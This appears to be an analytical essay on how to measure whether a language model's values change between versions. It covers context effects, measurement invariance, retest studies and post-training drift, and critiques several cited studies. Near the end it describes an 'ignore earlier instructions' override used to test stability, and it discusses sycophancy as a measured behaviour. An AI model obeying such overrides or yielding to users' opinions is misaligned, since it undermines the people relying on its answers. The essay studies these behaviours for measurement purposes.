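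In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of a personality test at once, using 13 small models. Only the persona that the model had to play was supposed to affect the answers. The other four parts were the wording of the persona, the instructions, the wording of the items and the symbols for the options. For many items, these four together explained more of the variation than the persona did. Much of the variation remained unexplained, which they attribute to interactions between the parts. A study of change has to estimate such interactions, because the version-by-context effect is one of them.

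### Two versions in five contexts

Suppose a model gives feedback on five kinds of work, and a tester measures how often it chooses an honest reply over a kind one. She takes 400 independent samples for each version in each context. (These numbers are invented.)

| Context | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points | Standard error of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 80% | 70% | −10 | 3.0 |
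| Business plan | 60% | 70% | +10 | 3.4 |
| Cover letter | 70% | 60% | −10 | 3.4 |
| Poem | 40% | 50% | +10 | 3.5 |
| Wedding speech | 50% | 60% | +10 | 3.5 |
| Average | 60% | 62% | +2 | 4.9 |

The *standard error* is the typical size of the error in an estimate. For a single context, it comes from sampling alone:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₂(1 − p₂)/400)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Each 10-point shift is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them, even after allowing for the fact that the tester looked at five.

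The standard error of the average is larger because it reflects uncertainty about the average change across all contexts like these. The five changes have a standard deviation of 11.0 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 4.9. A rise of 2 points is well within that, so the tester can't detect any average change. If she cares only about these five contexts, only sampling error counts and the standard error drops to 1.5 points, but the rise is still too small to detect.

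The squared distances of the ten percentages from their overall average of 61% add up to 1,290. Differences between contexts account for 1,040 of this, or 81%, and the average difference between versions accounts for 10, or less than 1%. The remaining 240, or 19%, is the version-by-context part, which measures how much the change between versions differed from one context to another. Sampling noise explains only about a tenth of that 240. The update therefore had a clear effect, and almost all of it was specific to the context.

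More samples in these five contexts would barely help to settle whether the average rose. Even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 4.9 to about 4.7. The tester could instead spread her 4,000 queries over 100 contexts, with 20 samples per version in each. If the new contexts varied as much as the first five, the standard error of the average would fall to about 1.8. But the standard error for each single context would rise to about 15 points, so she could no longer detect a 10-point shift in feedback on code. She has to decide beforehand whether to look for an average change or for changes in particular contexts.

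The samples also have to be independent, and repeated answers at a temperature of zero are not. If all 400 samples use the same prompt wording, the shift may be specific to that wording.

Whether the model's values stayed the same depends on which definition of sameness the tester chose:

| What has to stay the same | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| The share in every context, within 5 points | Probably changed, since all five estimates moved by 10 |
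| The preferences that hold in all five contexts | Unclear |
| The ranking for feedback on code | Same, though the preference weakened |
| The average share | No detectable change |

The second verdict is unclear because the result for poems is too close to call. In version 1, neither honesty nor kindness wins in every context. In version 2, honesty wins in every context except poems, where its estimated share is exactly 50%. The model has acquired a preference that holds in all five contexts if the true share is 51%, but not if it is 49%.

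A tester who looked only at code would report a fall in honesty, and one who looked only at poems would report a rise. The estimated average across contexts rises if code and cover letters together get less than half of the weight, and falls if they get more. Version 2's preferences are also more stable across contexts, ranging from 50% to 70% instead of version 1's 40% to 80%, and this is itself a change between versions.

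### When the same score means something else

The example counts how often a model picks the honest reply. Claiming that one version *values* honesty less than the other requires a further inference about what explains those choices. That inference is justified only if the test works the same way for both versions.

Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, quotes a definition by William Meredith from 1993:

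F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the attribute that the test is meant to measure, and g is the group. Among people or models with the same level y of the attribute, scores must have the same distribution in every group. When the question is whether a model has changed, the groups are the two versions of the model.

A weaker form, *metric invariance*, is enough for some comparisons. Suppose a rating follows the rule

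score = τ + λξ + noise

where τ is the starting level and λ is how strongly the score responds to the attribute. Metric invariance requires λ to be the same for both versions but lets τ differ. Say a model's priority on honesty is 3 for code and 2 for poems, and λ is 1. If τ is 1 in the first version, the average ratings are 4 and 3. If training makes the second version agree with everything a little more, τ might rise to 1.5, and the ratings would be 4.5 and 3.5. Both ratings went up although neither priority changed. But the gap between code and poems is 1 in both versions, because τ cancels out. So under metric invariance, a tester can trust a change in the gap between contexts even when she can't trust a change in the level.

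Invariance often fails between people and models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models took a standard personality test. They tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also didn't group into five traits as people's do, even though some scales had high internal consistency. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than a model and a person, but a tester can't assume invariance between them without checking.

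Organisational psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked staff to rate themselves before and after a training course. A manager might rate her listening as 4 out of 5 before the course and 3 after it. She may have become a worse listener, or she may have learned what good listening involves and now mark herself more strictly. Organisational psychologists distinguish three kinds of change, each of which could arise in a model.

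- *Alpha change* is a real change on a scale that has stayed the same. Retraining might make a model choose the honest reply more often when it faces the same conflict and understands it in the same way.
- *Beta change* is a recalibration of the scale. A new version might give more 5s to everything, or hedge more, without changing what it puts first.
- *Gamma change* is a change in what the concept means. An older version might treat honesty as not saying anything false, and a newer one as also volunteering bad news. Their scores for "honesty" would then measure different things.

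Forced choices don't use a rating scale, but recalibration can still affect them. Suppose that in a Thurstonian model, honesty's mean utility is 0.5 above kindness's and their combined spread is 1. The language model then chooses honesty Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the time. If a new version has the same mean utilities but half the spread, it chooses honesty Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. Utilities have no fixed unit, so choices between these two outcomes can't show whether the gap doubled or the noise halved. Choices between many other outcomes can help. If every pair moves away from 50% in the same way, the language model has probably become more decisive, whereas a new priority should affect some pairs much more than others.

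A tester can check for recalibration in ratings by including statements and their opposites, along with some items whose answers shouldn't change. She can check for a change in meaning by testing whether items that used to be correlated still are. For example, if candour about code and candour about poems were correlated across contexts in the old version but not in the new one, a single honesty score no longer describes both.

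### Testing the same model again

The simplest repeated measurement is to give one model the same test twice. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) did this with seven models, using identical prompts and a short interval. In the extended version of the study, Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave more consistent answers across the two tests than GPT-4 and Gemini did, and consistency also depended on the questionnaire. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Differences between a model's two sets of answers came from sampling if its weights stayed the same, but the study couldn't show whether a company had replaced them. It also didn't vary the context, so it couldn't distinguish a change in one context from a general change.

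Another early study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), varied the instructions, items, language, option labels and option order. A study of change over time needs to vary how questions are asked in this way, but it also needs to compare model versions, which these variations don't do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' personality scores varied more than people's over repeated tests, and that rewording the items also changed models' answers. They conclude that a model's input drives its traits. This poor repeatability makes a later change harder to detect, but it doesn't show that any model changed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that most models answered alternate forms of a test about as consistently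 as people did, but were much less consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order. On one sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent answers only 19% of the time. Consistency under one kind of repetition therefore doesn't guarantee consistency under another.

The largest of these studies is *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), a working paper on eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Each model chose between two of Schwartz's ten values in dilemmas from seven professional fields, at a temperature of zero. It wrote five stories of its own for each dilemma. When Lee repeated some of the questions, between 91.7% and 98.6% of the choices were the same, depending on the model. But the models made the same choice across all five stories in only 57.4% to 69.2% of dilemmas.

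This comparison exaggerates the effect of the stories, because five answers all agree less often than two do. When five answers to a two-way choice don't all agree, they split four to one or three to two, so 60% or 40% of the pairs among them match. Two stories about the same dilemma must therefore have led to the same choice 74% to 83% of the time for the least consistent model, and 82% to 88% for the most consistent. Both ranges are below the lowest retest figure, so changing the story still affected choices more than repetition did. Lee also takes it as a sign of genuine preferences that at least three of the five answers agreed in every case, but with only two options, at least three of five answers must agree.

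Context had large effects in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose hedonism in 28.2% of all its comparisons and 49.4% of those about healthcare. But the retest used the same models under the same names, so it measures repeatability. The stated retest interval of three to four weeks also can't apply to all eight models, because Lee first tested two of them on 9 and 10 April and gives 10 April as the end of the study.

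### Comparing one release with the next

Comparing releases can show change over time if the test stays the same. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave the same gamble to 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Each model could take either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers sampled each choice 50 times to estimate the sure amount at which the model was indifferent. They varied the response format, the order of the options, whether the model saw all the sure amounts together, and whether it explained its reasoning first.

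Among the full-size models, the average point of indifference rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is what would be expected from a neutral chooser, one who simply compares expected winnings. The smaller "mini" model rose from 7.23 to 10.02 within one generation, while the "nano" model fell from 8.97 in the first generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

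Format also mattered less in later generations. Early models were closer to neutral when they saw all the amounts together or reasoned first, both of which make the arithmetic easier. A tester who used only the harder formats would therefore have measured a larger change between generations than one who used only the easier formats. Presentation still matters for some current models. Claude Opus 5's point of indifference moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the amounts together, compared with the 1.92 tokens that separate GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.6. (The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 more stable than its rivals, but its scores measure spread, so the higher figures mean that it is less stable.)

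This is good evidence that OpenAI's full-size models changed how they respond to this gamble, but weaker evidence that their attitude to risk changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models treat the gamble as a calculation of expected value. If so, the change resembles a gamma change, because the test now measures arithmetic instead of something like caution.

The neutrality also doesn't extend to every context. When the stakes were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but accepted about 8% less than the average winnings to avoid one worth $10 million. The researchers varied the stakes only for current models, so we don't know whether earlier generations responded to high stakes the same way. Their data therefore support a claim about change over time only for one gamble across several formats.

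Some comparisons between models don't measure change over time. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral scenarios and found that each company's larger, more capable models were further from the average American's judgments than its smaller ones. The difference may come from size, training or both, and it doesn't show how any one product changed.

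The survey of 106 models by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the full design because it tested every model in the same contexts. But its dispersion figures for successive OpenAI models can't show whether the answers themselves changed. Two releases can have the same dispersion even if their answers moved in opposite directions in half the contexts.

### Following values through post-training

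Researchers who train a model themselves can save copies of its weights, called *checkpoints*, at many points during training and test each one. They know exactly what changed between two tests, while outsiders rarely know this about a commercial release.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers per question. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and they treated the average over a topic as the model's value on that topic. *Drift magnitude* is how much the average probability of a stance differs between two checkpoints.

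Supervised fine-tuning had large, rapid effects on the model's stances, and these effects depended on the training data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the majority stance in the data, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

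The first measurement in this sequence is not fully comparable with the others because Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" only to the questions for the untrained base models. The first drift therefore reflects both a new version of the model and a new question format. The rise in neutrality could also be a beta change. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often gave cautious replies, and a model that imitates them may learn to hedge without changing which side it would pick if forced to. A forced choice at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

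The format is the same before and after the later stage, which trains a model to favour some answers over others, so the comparison is cleaner. The researchers conclude that this stage causes minimal drift with standard data. That seems too strong, because one method raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than the 0.15 they report for immigration with Alpaca. They do show that the data matter at this stage too, since one common method, *direct preference optimization*, increased support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides. But they never varied the task or role, so they measured these changes only in answers to plain questions. An average over 50 questions can also stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions.

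Something like this happens with *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their released versions in 29 lineages. The overall amount of sycophancy rose in some and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. The set of questions that made a model give in changed far more. The median similarity between the base model's pattern and the released model's was only 0.03, where 1 would mean identical patterns. A tester who compared only the overall amounts would have missed most of this change. Noisy answers from base models could account for part of it, but the pattern kept changing during post-training, when models answer more reliably.

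A model's training history can also affect how it responds to context later. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0% to 100%, then trained them further on new mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every checkpoint close to neutral, but direct preference optimization on a balanced mixture left most of the original leaning in place. So two models updated on the same data can differ in whether their preferences persist.

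Preferences can pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had the trained models answer 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three sets, including one on school mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same political, educational or religious leaning, even though the material contained no explicit opinion questions. Companies that train a new release on an older one's answers might therefore carry over preferences unintentionally.

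To test stability, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that attributed the other group's usual answer to some source. In a second test, they told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give that answer. The table shows how often this made Llama 3.1 8B switch answers. All three groups of checkpoints were close to neutral after two stages of training.

| Leaning after the first stage | Leaning after the second stage | Switched after the endorsement | Switched after the instruction |
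| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Neutral | 21% | 58% |
| Republican | Neutral | 4% | 7% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 1% | 5% |

Adding one sentence to the questions reveals a large difference between these checkpoints, whose values would seem much the same on the plain questions alone. This is probably because a neutral score can arise in two ways. A model trained on balanced data from the start may be close to undecided on every question, whereas one that began with a leaning may give firm Democratic answers to half of the questions and firm Republican answers to the rest. The test covered only one model's answers on party politics, and an endorsement is a narrow kind of context. But it measured each checkpoint with and without the added sentence, so unlike a comparison of average scores, it can support a claim that two versions respond differently to context.
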